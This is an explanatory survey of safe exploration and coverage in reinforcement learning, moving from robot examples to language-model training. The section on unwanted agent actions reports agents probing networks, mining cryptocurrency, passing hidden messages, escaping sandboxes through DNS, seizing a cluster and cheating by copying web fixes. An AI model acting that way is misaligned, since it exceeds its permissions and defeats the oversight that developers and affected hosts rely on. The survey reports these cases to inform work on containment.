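Here, a is an allowance for the harm that random actions can add, and m is an extra margin. ActSafe also runs the most uncertain policy it can certify as safe.

Suppose the cost is 1 if the robot scrapes a wall during a run and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the chance of a scrape. The limit τ is 0.10, the allowance a is 0.01 and the margin m is 0.02. If the model puts the baseline policy's cost at 0.04, the robot can run only that policy until 0.04 + U is below 0.07, or U is below 0.03. Each run makes the model more accurate along the baseline route. Once U has fallen to 0.02, the robot compares each policy's total with 0.09.

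| Policy | Estimated cost | Uncertainty | Total | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Small detour | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Unfamiliar corridor | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | No |

The robot takes the detour because it is the more uncertain of the two admissible policies. The unfamiliar corridor has the lowest estimated cost, but the robot must avoid it until other runs have reduced the uncertainty. The detour's true cost is at most 0.09 and random actions add at most 0.01, so the total is at most 0.10, which is within the limit.

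In the planning phase, the agent receives a reward and possibly a new cost function with a new limit. It picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost plus uncertainty is within the limit.

### What makes safety look cheap

Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SWEET stays within its safety limit in every episode of exploration and then finds a safe, nearly optimal policy for any reward and safety limit. With finitely many states, the number of episodes grows with HS²A/ε², the same rate as for the best unconstrained method they compare it with, so they claim that safety requires almost no extra episodes.

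Even an agent confined to safe policies can learn enough about unsafe ones to plan for a different limit later, because the limit applies to expected cost. A policy that scrapes a wall on every run is inadmissible, but a mixture that uses it occasionally and otherwise follows the baseline policy can be admissible. If the model is already accurate, a mixture that uses the harmful policy with probability g has an expected cost of 0.04(1 − g) + g, which stays within the limit of 0.09 as long as g is at most 0.052. The robot may therefore scrape the wall on purpose in about one run in 19.

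The proof relies on such mixtures. SWEET measures uncertainty so that a mixture's uncertainty is at least the average of its parts' uncertainties, weighted by how often it uses each part. If the mixture above has an uncertainty of at most 0.001, the harmful policy's own uncertainty is therefore at most about 0.019. The extra margin m guarantees that a mixture of this kind always exists. In general, any policy's uncertainty is at most 2/m times the stopping threshold, which is 100 times the threshold when m is 0.02.

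SWEET covers dangerous states by visiting them rarely. With a limit of 0.10 per episode, a thousand episodes can include a hundred scrapes on average and still stay within the limit that the theorem guarantees.

The bound on the number of episodes also contains constant factors that can be large. One is 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. If some policy never scrapes a wall, Δ is 0.10 and the factor is 100. With a limit of one fall per thousand deliveries, the factor is a million if some policy never falls. If the limit changes between exploration and planning, the bound gains another factor of the same kind. These factors do not depend on the number of states or the accuracy ε, so safety does not change how the bound grows with either. The robot could still need many more episodes, although the true increase may be smaller because the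 bounds are upper limits.

A second version of SWEET handles *low-rank* problems, which are like linear ones except that the agent must also learn the features. It takes occasional random actions at two steps of each episode, so the algorithm includes an allowance for them. The version for finitely many states sets this allowance to zero. In the low-rank version, the main term of the bound also has a factor of 1/κ², where κ is the baseline policy's guaranteed distance from the limit. For example, a baseline policy with a cost of 0.04 under a limit of 0.10 has κ = 0.06, which gives a factor of about 280. A more cautious baseline policy has a larger κ, so the algorithm needs much less data.

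The agent needs considerable prior knowledge in both versions. It knows the cost function, so it only has to learn how often each action leads to a fall, not that falling is harmful. Huang and colleagues argue that requiring a baseline policy is reasonable because many engineering systems, such as mobile phone networks, already have safe rules or expert operators.

### A limit on every step

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) studies learning without a baseline policy or a known cost function. The cost limit applies to each step, so a low cost at one step can't make up for a high cost at another. The agent receives noisy measurements of the cost of each state it enters. Since it starts with no information, it will exceed the limit at times, and the paper examines the total amount by which it does so.

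Their algorithm for reward-free exploration starts by treating every state as safe, the opposite of SWEET's approach, and reclassifies states as it receives measurements. It also works backwards from the unsafe states to mark other states as *potentially unsafe*, meaning that every action there has some chance of leading to an unsafe state or another potentially unsafe one. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop is an example. The agent then explores where it is most uncertain, using only actions that avoid all the states it has marked so far as unsafe or potentially unsafe.

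After T steps, the total excess over the limit is at most about √(ST), plus a term that does not grow with T. With 100 states, the first term is about 10,000 after a million steps and 100,000 after a hundred million. The bound on the total keeps rising, but the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. For the related problem with a reward, Xiong and colleagues prove that any algorithm that reliably learns to earn good returns must incur an excess of this order in some environments. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear amount, the agent can recognise unsafe states after a few visits, and the bound on its total excess hardly grows with time.

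Safety again adds relatively little to the number of episodes needed when ε is small, because the extra term grows with 1/ε and the main term with 1/ε². But in this setting the agent identifies unsafe states by entering them, so collecting the data involves harm.

### Entropy under a cost limit

A robot with dozens of sensor readings has too many states for these algorithms to list, and usually no known features. The usual approach for such robots is to maximise state entropy subject to a cost limit. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, state the problem as

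$$\max_\pi\; H(d_\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\Big]\le d$$

where d_π is the distribution of states that the policy visits in an episode of T steps, c_t is the cost at step t and d is the limit. The costs are not discounted, since a limit often stands for something physical, such as the capacity of a battery.

CEM combines MEPOL's entropy estimate with a Lagrangian weight on cost. Summing undiscounted costs over a long episode makes policy updates noisy, so CEM uses discounted costs to compute the direction of each update and the undiscounted total to set the weight.

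Yang and Spaan tested CEM on five simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. The simplest was a flat area with a hazard in the middle, and the most complex was a car with 56 state variables driving among fixed and moving hazards. MEPOL, which ignores safety, covered the most ground, including the dangerous areas, and exceeded the safety limit. Two other methods, one rewarding random actions and the other rewarding states far from their neighbours, stayed within the limit. They did well on the two classic control tasks but explored poorly on the other three. Only CEM both stayed within the limit and covered the safe areas well. As with other Lagrangian methods, these results describe the policy at the end of training.

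Yang and Spaan then measured how much the balance between coverage and safety matters to an agent that later learns a task. They used the framework from *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), in which an exploration policy, the guide, helps a second policy, the student, to learn the task. While the student is still unsafe, it imitates the guide, and the guide takes control when the student starts to act dangerously. Yang and Spaan compared three guides on two Safety Gym tasks.

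- *MEPOL's policy* led to high rewards quickly, but the student was not clearly safer than an agent that learned from scratch.
- *The policy trained on random actions* kept the student safe, but its rewards were lower than those of an agent that learned from scratch.
- *CEM's policy* led to high rewards quickly and kept the student safe.

The second result is the most informative because it shows that a safe guide can still do more harm than good to the student's learning. The comparison with MEPOL's policy is less fair because the student lost one of its two protections. The researchers switched off the guide's ability to take control, since an unsafe guide could not have rescued the student.

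### A guarantee for the policy that the robot will use

Theoretical guarantees for constrained entropy maximisation have often applied to an average over training. In the closest earlier result for policies such as neural networks, Ying and colleagues (2025) show that the policies' average entropy over training approaches the best possible and that their average cost approaches the limit. The average can meet the limit while the latest policy breaks it, as in Szepesvári's two-state example, and training may stop at such a policy. Averaging the networks' weights does not help, because the resulting network may not behave like an average of the policies.

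Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, prove a guarantee for the last policy their method produces. The method, PGP, replaces the Lagrangian weight with a penalty of β times the square of the excess cost. In each round, the agent runs a batch of episodes and estimates how often it visits each state-action pair. It uses these estimates to give each pair a temporary reward, which is higher for rarely visited pairs and, if the policy is over the cost limit, lower for costly ones. It then takes one ordinary policy-gradient step, a small change to the policy that raises the expected temporary reward, and discards that reward.

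A squared penalty generally lets the policy exceed the limit slightly, as in the two-state example, so β must be larger when greater accuracy is required. The theorem shows that, on average over the randomness of training, the final policy comes within ε of the highest permitted entropy and exceeds the limit by at most ε. The number of episodes needed grows with 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64. Wolf and colleagues call this relatively large and expect that better methods could reduce it.

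Their proof assumes that small changes in how often the policy visits each state always correspond to small changes in its parameters. They verify this for policies that store a separate preference for each state and action, but not for neural networks. Their supporting result for these simple policies also assumes that a run can start in any state. Yang and Spaan deliberately avoid that case, because an agent that can start anywhere gets much of its coverage without exploring.

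The researchers compared PGP with Ying and colleagues' method, which uses a Lagrangian weight. They saved the policy after each round late in training and counted how many of these policies met each test. One environment was a small grid world with a cost limit. In the other, a cart had to stay near the middle of its track, but could explore fully only by swinging up its attached pole.

| Test | PGP | Lagrangian method |
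|---|---|---|
| Grid: over the limit by at most 0.1 | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| Grid: over the limit by at most 0.01 | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| Cart: over the limit by at most 0.1 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| Cart: over the limit by at most 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |
| Cart: pole up for more than 60 steps | 86.1% | 41.6% |

The theorem does not cover the cart, because its position and speed vary continuously, but the advantage is about as large there. In the grid world, PGP's entropy was only slightly below that of an agent with no safety limit. The strength of the penalty also needed little tuning. Raising β from 1 to 100 in the grid world increased the training time from about 5,000 rounds to 10,000 but left the final entropy almost unchanged. However, about one in 13 of the policies saved in the grid world exceeded the limit by more than 0.01, so a designer should test the final policy before using it.

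The trade-off was more gradual in a third experiment, where Wolf and colleagues limited how far the agent's visits could differ from those of a reference policy, instead of limiting cost. The reference policy always steered a point towards the centre of an area. With a tight limit, the agent stayed mostly near the centre. As they relaxed the limit, its visits spread more evenly over the area. A designer who trusts an existing policy but cannot write down a cost function could use this kind of limit.

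### Random actions and varied observations

Researchers in this field use "entropy" for two quantities that have different effects under a safety limit. *Policy entropy* measures how randomly the agent chooses actions in each state. *State entropy*, or *observation entropy* if the agent sees only part of the state, measures how varied the agent's experience is. Many common algorithms add a bonus for policy entropy to encourage exploration.

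*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini et al., 2024) compared a bonus for random actions with a bonus for new observations in teams of simulated rovers that had to avoid collisions. The rovers earned a reward only if enough of them observed the same point of interest together. In one test, six rovers had a strict collision limit, and a point needed two observers. The team with the bonus for random actions did worst. It kept breaking the limit, so its Lagrangian weight kept growing. A team with no bonus had the fewest collisions but earned much less reward than the team with the bonus for new observations. When a point needed four observers and the limit was looser, the three teams had similar numbers of collisions, and the bonus for new observations again led to the highest reward.

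Random exploration quickly uses up a strict safety limit because the agent also acts randomly next to hazards. Suppose a robot has to walk 50 steps along an unfenced edge. At each step, it moves in a random direction with probability ε, and one of the four directions leads over the edge. The expected number of random moves over the edge is 50 × ε ÷ 4 = 12.5ε. To keep this below one in a thousand, ε must be below 0.00008, or one random move in 12,500 steps, which is too few to discover much. A robot that seeks new observations instead can walk straight along the edge and explore the area at the far end.

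Without any bonus, a team can also become too cautious. In some of the tasks that Aydeniz and colleagues studied, agents without the observation bonus learned early to avoid collisions by standing still, and then failed the task. The bonus mattered less in a game where agents had to mislead an opponent about their target. All the constrained methods reached a similar reward there, although the team with the observation bonus and a shared limit on collisions reached it in about half the time.

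Yang and Spaan found a similar problem with single agents, where their policy trained on random actions explored poorly on the harder tasks. That policy stayed within its safety limit by being too conservative, whereas the rovers exceeded theirs. Random actions can still be used safely, as in SWEET's low-rank version, which sets aside part of the limit for them in advance.

### States that are never safe to visit

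SWEET can learn about a dangerous route because its limit allows occasional harm. If the designer rules out falls altogether, no mixture may include a policy that enters the stairwell, and the robot collects no data there. It doesn't need any if every later task has the same rule, because no permitted policy will enter the stairwell. The robot can then leave the stairwell out of its coverage, much as Jin and colleagues leave out states that no policy can reach, though it still has to know where the edge is. The missing data matters only if a later task has a looser rule, for example if someone fits the robot with tracks and wants it to use the stairs.

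In that case, the robot needs another source of data. It can draw conclusions from nearby safe states if the environment changes gradually between nearby states, learn from records of other machines, or practise in a simulator or laboratory where falls do no lasting damage. Yang, Simão and colleagues train their guide this last way, so it may act unsafely during training. The guide receives a cost signal but no task reward, so it learns to explore safely without being tied to one task.

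They prove that a policy that is safe in the laboratory is also safe in the real environment if three conditions hold. First, the same actions must be available in both. Second, the laboratory's safety limit must be at least as strict as the real one. Third, if two real states look the same in the laboratory because it leaves out some details, any given action must lead to the same expected future cost in both states, whatever the robot does afterwards. A laboratory can therefore ignore the address on a parcel, which has no effect on falls, but it can't treat wet and dry floors as the same, because braking late is more dangerous on a wet floor.

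Under this theorem a safe policy transfers, but that falls short of full coverage. To plan a route down the stairs, the robot would also need accurate probabilities for where each action leads, as in reward-free exploration. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a doctoral thesis from Delft, also points out that simulators this accurate are often unavailable. Their accuracy is hardest to check where the robot depends on it most, because the designer can routinely compare simulated corridors with real ones but can test the simulated stairwell directly only by letting a robot fall down the real one.

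## Coverage and safety in the training of language models

A language model that only writes text can practise without a simulator, because nobody has to act on what it writes during training. Coverage is a harder problem, since training on right and wrong answers tends to narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Safety during learning becomes a problem once the model can also run programs and send requests over a network. In 2025 and 2026, developers reported that some such models took actions during training that nobody had asked for, with real effects outside the task.

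### States, actions and checkable answers

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the transition adds the new token to the end. Researchers often simplify this. *Poly-EPO* (2026), for example, presents both the usual Markov decision process and a version in which the model chooses a whole response in one step and receives one reward for it.

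The reward often comes from a program that checks the response, for example by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running tests on code. This is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes several responses to each prompt. The algorithm then raises the probability of responses that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model learns little or nothing from a group whose responses are all right or all wrong.

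A robot has to learn where its actions lead, but the result of adding a token to a text is already known. Reward-free exploration, which gathers data about transitions, would therefore provide no new information. Training has to identify which responses are right, and there are far too many to try. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The guarantees for covering a finite set of states require more episodes as the number of states grows, so they are useless here.

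### Why the range of solutions narrows

Suppose a model solves a maths problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Training changes the mix of the two methods, even though both always give the right answer and any mix therefore earns the same reward, as with the two equally rewarded rooms.

In a simple version of the algorithm, each option has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Each update changes an option's score by its probability times its reward minus the average reward, which here is 0.7. With a step size of 1, A's score rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and B's by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, while the score for failing drops by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The probability of A rises to 67.5%, and the probability of failing falls to 22.8%. The probability of B also falls, from 10% to 9.7%, although B is always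 right, and the next update lowers it again.

Sampling adds to the effect. If the model writes eight responses, there is a 43% chance that none of them uses method B, and in that case only method A can become more likely.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop, in which reinforcing successes concentrates the model's choices, leaving it fewer alternatives to explore. Developers track the entropy of the next token to detect this loop. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the formula for state entropy, but replaces the share of visits with the probability of each possible next token. *What Broke & Why* recorded a fall in entropy from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps in one training run of a search agent. With only two candidate tokens, the likelier one would have a probability of about 95% at the first value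 and 99% at the second. Very high entropy is also a problem, because the model then writes incoherently.

Random actions and varied states nearly coincide in text generation, unlike in robotics, because text only grows and each different choice of token leads to a different text. The entropy over whole responses exactly equals the expected sum of the entropies at each token. But neither quantity measures variety of method, since a hundred copies of one proof in different words can have high entropy.

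*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lost more entropy were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. It also found that entropy depends on how far a single update is allowed to change a token's probability, how many updates reuse older responses, and how varied the training data are.

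The narrowing comes from the learning algorithm, and the task doesn't require it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes work that treats a maths problem as a tree of steps with a reward only at the end, and proves that the best policy can be derived from the value each step has when all later steps are random. A step has a positive value exactly when a right answer can be reached from it, so a model that takes only such steps always succeeds and can keep every route to a right answer. These values are hard to estimate for long solutions, because random steps almost never reach a right answer.

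### Pass@k before and after training

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark averages this over its problems. Suppose that a *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first one 90% of the time by method A. It never solves the second, which requires method B.

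| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found such a crossover in several model families, with several training algorithms, on benchmarks in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts and the base models with many. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. The paper concluded that the base model limited what the trained models could do. By contrast, *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, added new ways of reasoning.

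Pass@k is a generous measure when k is large, because a lucky guess counts as a success. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of producing it within 1,000 attempts. Code that passes a set of tests is much harder to guess, though, so luck is a less plausible explanation for the coding results.

A person who wants one good answer should still prefer the trained model in the example. The loss of coverage matters when a program can check many attempts. It also matters for further training, which can reinforce only what the model sometimes produces.

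Later work qualifies the 2025 result. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied agents that search for documents to answer questions, varying both the number of attempts and the amount of interaction allowed in each, and found that reinforcement learning enlarged the set of problems the agent could solve. The two findings are compatible, since looking things up over several rounds differs from writing out a solution in one go, but they rule out a general claim that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable. By October 2026, *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) was more cautious, citing reports that RLVR "can" raise pass@1 while reducing pass@k or the diversity of answers.

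Some researchers train models directly for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Like state entropy, pass@k is nonlinear, so the reward for a success has to change as the model improves. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, the slope is 3.8 at p = 0.1 and less than a millionth at p = 0.9, so training concentrates on problems that the model seldom solves.

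### Exploration bonuses for language models

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many bonuses that researchers have added to RLVR. Some reward entropy, and others reward responses that differ in meaning from the rest or on which a small prediction network makes large errors. Still others reward rare final answers. Long responses almost never repeat, but many different solutions end in the same number, so the rarity of a final answer can be measured. The survey of reward modelling reports that bonuses for rare or diverse answers reduced the loss of entropy and improved accuracy.

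A bonus for entropy alone is riskier. *LAD* (2026) objects that it can move the optimum away from the original goal, which is a serious concern because the response space is so large. With a bonus of weight α, the best policy chooses each response with probability proportional to e^(r/α), where r is the response's reward. Suppose one response is right and has a reward of 1, while 1,000 wrong ones have a reward of 0. The best policy is then wrong 4% of the time with α = 0.1 and 87% of the time with α = 0.2.

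Hu and colleagues therefore give their novelty bonus to diverse correct solutions and let the model restart from promising partial solutions. Compared with GRPO, their method raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, by about 5 points and its pass@16 by about 7 on six maths benchmarks.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) found that adding a novelty bonus directly to the reward left a model worse than its base model at tasks it could do before. The paper's explanation is that most new strategies fail at first, so a model that pursues them produces mostly failures. Its method, ExpDis, uses two copies of the model. The explorer receives the bonus, and the student learns from the explorer's successful solutions. With Qwen3-4B on five maths benchmarks, the student had a higher pass@1 and pass@64 than DAPO, a standard RLVR algorithm, with the same amount of compute.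 It stayed ahead even when DAPO trained for four times as long.

Bonuses do not always help, as the study of document-searching agents shows. One version of the agent earned an extra 0.1 when it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. It learned to solve four new problems but could no longer solve three old ones, and this net gain of one was smaller than that of the agent with the plain reward. The base model had already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem, so the bonus had little to add.

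These comparisons are mostly between training methods, on small models and with no more than 64 attempts. They show that a well-placed bonus can improve on ordinary RLVR, but not whether it also removes the base model's advantage at hundreds of attempts.

### Safe RLHF

No program can check whether a response is helpful or harmless. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences. If a single score covers both helpfulness and safety, the language model may become more helpful at the expense of safety, as *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes.

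*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied the constrained Markov decision process to this problem. People judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and their judgements are used to train a reward model and a cost model. The language model is then trained to maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit. A further term keeps the model close to its starting point. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model learns from comparisons which of two responses is more harmful, and learns from separate labels to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below.

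The algorithm is a Lagrangian method, with a weight λ on cost that it adjusts during training. It scores each response only at the last token and keeps a moving average of the cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives the update as

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where α is a step size and J_C is the average cost relative to the limit. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and J_C is 2, the new weight is e^0.2 = 1.22. If J_C is −2, it is 0.82. The weight can never become negative. The algorithm also divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, so raising λ from 1 to 3 raises the share of cost from one half to three quarters without making the updates larger.

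*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that this training lowered the cost scores of Alpaca-7B, an early open model, on prompts written to provoke harmful responses. A learned cost model assigned these scores, so they are only as accurate as that model is on the new responses.

The limit on average cost is weaker here than it was for the delivery robot. The robot's cost is never negative, but a safe response has a negative cost, which can offset a harmful one. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, and the model meets a limit of zero. The average also depends on the prompts. Suppose the average cost is 4 for prompts that invite harm and −1 for all others. If a tenth of the training prompts invite harm, the overall average is −0.5. If half of the users' prompts do, the average is 1.5, and the same model breaks the limit.

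Several successors change the form of the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable weight. A high-confidence guarantee reduces the uncertainty from limited data, but it can't correct a cost model that scores a harmful response as safe.

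Safe RLHF and its successors aim to make the trained model's responses to users safe. They don't limit how many harmful responses the model writes during training, and the algorithm needs some of these to learn from.

### Unwanted actions by agents in training

Training has immediate effects when the model can run code. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a model that carries out software tasks with tools. A firewall at Alibaba Cloud reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but when they compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that ROME's own tool calls had caused the violations.

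The agent had probed internal networks, opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been prompted to do any of this, and the tasks did not require it. The developers attribute the behaviour to optimisation by reinforcement learning. The matching times are good evidence that the agent was responsible, but they don't show that the reward caused the behaviour. In response, the developers built tasks with hidden security hazards and trained the model on examples of safe behaviour in them.

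OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger case in more detail. In May and June 2026, the company began reinforcement learning on several research models. In many training environments, the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But they could reach an internal service for installing software, and some used it to leave messages for other agents and send requests to the internet. Later agents found the messages and learned the methods from them.

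During one training run, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training reinforced these attempts, which the company thinks may have shaped the model's later behaviour. In July, during security evaluations rather than training, agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

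Unsolvable tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. An agent that keeps exploring until it succeeds has no reason to stop on such a task, and more and more of the options it has left to try are ones it was not supposed to have. OpenAI now also rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

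The case also undermines the assumption that every episode starts afresh, which most guarantees for safe exploration rely on. OpenAI's agents started each task in a new virtual computer, but the shared service kept their messages, so one episode changed what was possible in the next. When the company rebuilt and cleared the service, the agents found another way to leave messages.

### Isolation and restricted permissions

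Developers limit harm during training mainly by running the agent's programs in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. A sandbox serves as a safety filter, but it usually blocks actions by type or destination, regardless of their purpose.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a network restriction for agents that learn to repair software. It blocks outgoing connections by default, allowing only those to the training program and a restricted source of software packages. According to the paper, the block must be enforced in the network itself, because the agent can alter settings inside its own virtual computer. Each sandbox also tests the block when it starts, and the episode fails immediately if a forbidden address responds.

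These restrictions also protect the reward. *Arctic-SWE* cites an audit of 731 agent runs on software tasks, which attributed 57% of the cheating to agents finding the published fix on the web and copying it. One leading model achieved 63% of its successes on a standard test by retrieving the fix. An agent with open web access would have learned to search for answers instead of working them out.

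DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, sets permissions for each task. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes limits on which files an agent may read or write, and lists of permitted network destinations that can change between stages of a task. The paper states that no single mechanism can prevent all misbehaviour, and that these controls are not a general defence against destructive actions.

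A shield's safety can be proved only with a complete model of what can happen, which nobody has for a modern computer system. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July incident, but the agents combined flaws that were unknown at the time. OpenAI then tightened its controls, but on 20 September an agent on a search task got out again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent sent queries to a public chatbot through the service that translates website names into network addresses. If agents find a gap in only one episode in a million, they are still almost certain to find it in a run of ten million episodes, and if using it leads to a higher reward, training makes that behavior more common.

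Methods that expand outward from a known safe region offer little help either. They rely on similar actions having similar results, but one wrong character in a command can delete a whole disk instead of one folder. They also need a safe starting policy, and ROME's developers could not have certified one before they knew what the agent might try.

After the September incident, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments with several layers of isolation, which the company had its strongest models attack to find gaps. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company then resumed training without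 internet access.

Training an agent without internet access reduces coverage. The agent gets no experience of live websites, so its developers have to supply copies of whatever it should learn to use. After deployment, it may encounter pages and services that the developers did not copy.

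## Whether coverage and safety belong in the agent's objective

Cutting off an agent's internet access prevents some kinds of harm without changing what the agent is rewarded for. A designer could instead subtract reward for harmful actions, or trust that an agent skilled at maximising reward will avoid trouble that reduces it. Designers face the same choice with coverage. Some researchers think neither safety nor coverage needs its own term in the objective, because an ideal agent would explore and take care exactly as much as needed to maximise reward.

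### What an ideal agent does with reward alone

Suppose the delivery robot finds a third route, through a storeroom. If the storeroom's far door is open, the robot reaches the office in two moves and earns 8.1. If the door is locked, the robot turns back, arrives after five moves and earns 5.90. Taking the corridors earns 7.29. If the robot has found such doors open in one building out of four, trying the storeroom earns 6.45 on average, which is 0.84 less than taking the corridors.

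But the robot will then know whether the door is open. If it is, each later delivery earns 0.81 more, so the average gain is 0.20 per later delivery. Trying the door is worth it if at least five deliveries follow, and a robot that maximises its total reward will try it without any bonus for novelty.

To make this calculation, the robot has to treat its own knowledge as part of the state. In a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, the state includes everything the agent has observed so far, and the agent plans for how its beliefs will change. A policy that maximises expected return in this larger problem is called *Bayes-optimal*. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the *value of information* for such an agent as

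$$V_I(s,h)=V^*(s,h)-V^*(s,h_0)$$

where V* is the highest expected return from place s, h is what the agent has observed, and h₀ is what it knew at the start. A robot that has watched random pictures on the lobby screen for an hour has gained no value of information, because nothing it saw can improve a delivery. Ruling out an empty wing has positive value, because the robot no longer has to search there.

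The ideal agent also stops exploring when the expected benefit of the information is smaller than the reward it would give up to get it. In Lidayan and colleagues' example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, and there is a one-in-ten chance that a nearby bush is better food. The caterpillar checks the bush if its discount factor is large enough, and otherwise stays on the weed without learning whether the bush is better. Either choice is Bayes-optimal for the corresponding discount factor, so an ideal agent may never learn the best policy for its environment.

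Reward can also produce caution. Earlier, each delivery was a separate run, so a fall lost only one parcel. If a fall instead puts the robot permanently out of service, crossing the landing gains 0.73 on the present delivery but carries a 1% risk of losing all the later ones. The robot then keeps to the corridors until its last ten deliveries. It crosses the landing on each of those, because the deliveries still to come are worth too little for the risk to outweigh the gain.

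This caution protects only the robot's future reward, so it doesn't protect a person at the bottom of the stairs unless hurting them would also stop the deliveries. Exploration is a means to more reward, so a reward for deliveries can in principle account for all of its benefits. Avoiding injury to others matters to the designer for its own sake, and a reward for deliveries leaves it out.

### "Reward is enough" and its critics

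In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) apply similar reasoning to intelligence as a whole. They hypothesise that perception, language, social skills and other abilities all arise because they help an agent maximise reward in a sufficiently rich environment. Bowling and colleagues note that this differs from the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals that a reward can express. In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and invent tools. Silver and colleagues also point out that gathering information can use resources, such as the energy an animal needs to turn its head and check for predators.

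"Reward Is Enough" offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. It also accepts that some knowledge must come before experience, because a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Evolution supplies such knowledge in animals, but designers have to supply it in artificial agents. For example, a robot needs to know to avoid an open stairwell the first time it passes one.

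Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that a single reward can produce learning and imitation. They object to combining every goal into one number because one number cannot represent strict priorities such as Safety First. They also argue that a single reward is a special case of multiple rewards, a list with only one entry, whereas Silver and colleagues had treated problems with several objectives as the special case.

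Their practical argument matters more for safety. An agent that keeps separate estimates of delivery speed and danger can recognise an unfamiliar trade-off between them, and then ask a person or shut down. Their example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. Separate estimates also make it easier to find out why the agent did something harmful. They add that the pebble collector closely resembles a well-known AI safety thought experiment in which a machine uses up all available resources to make as many paperclips as possible.

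The two papers largely answer different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what could produce intelligence, while Vamplew and colleagues also ask what a designer should build. Even if the pebble reward produced a very capable agent, that would be no reason to expect the agent to be safe. But the reply by Vamplew and colleagues supports a separate signal for harm much more than one for coverage, because they accept that an agent can learn from a single reward.

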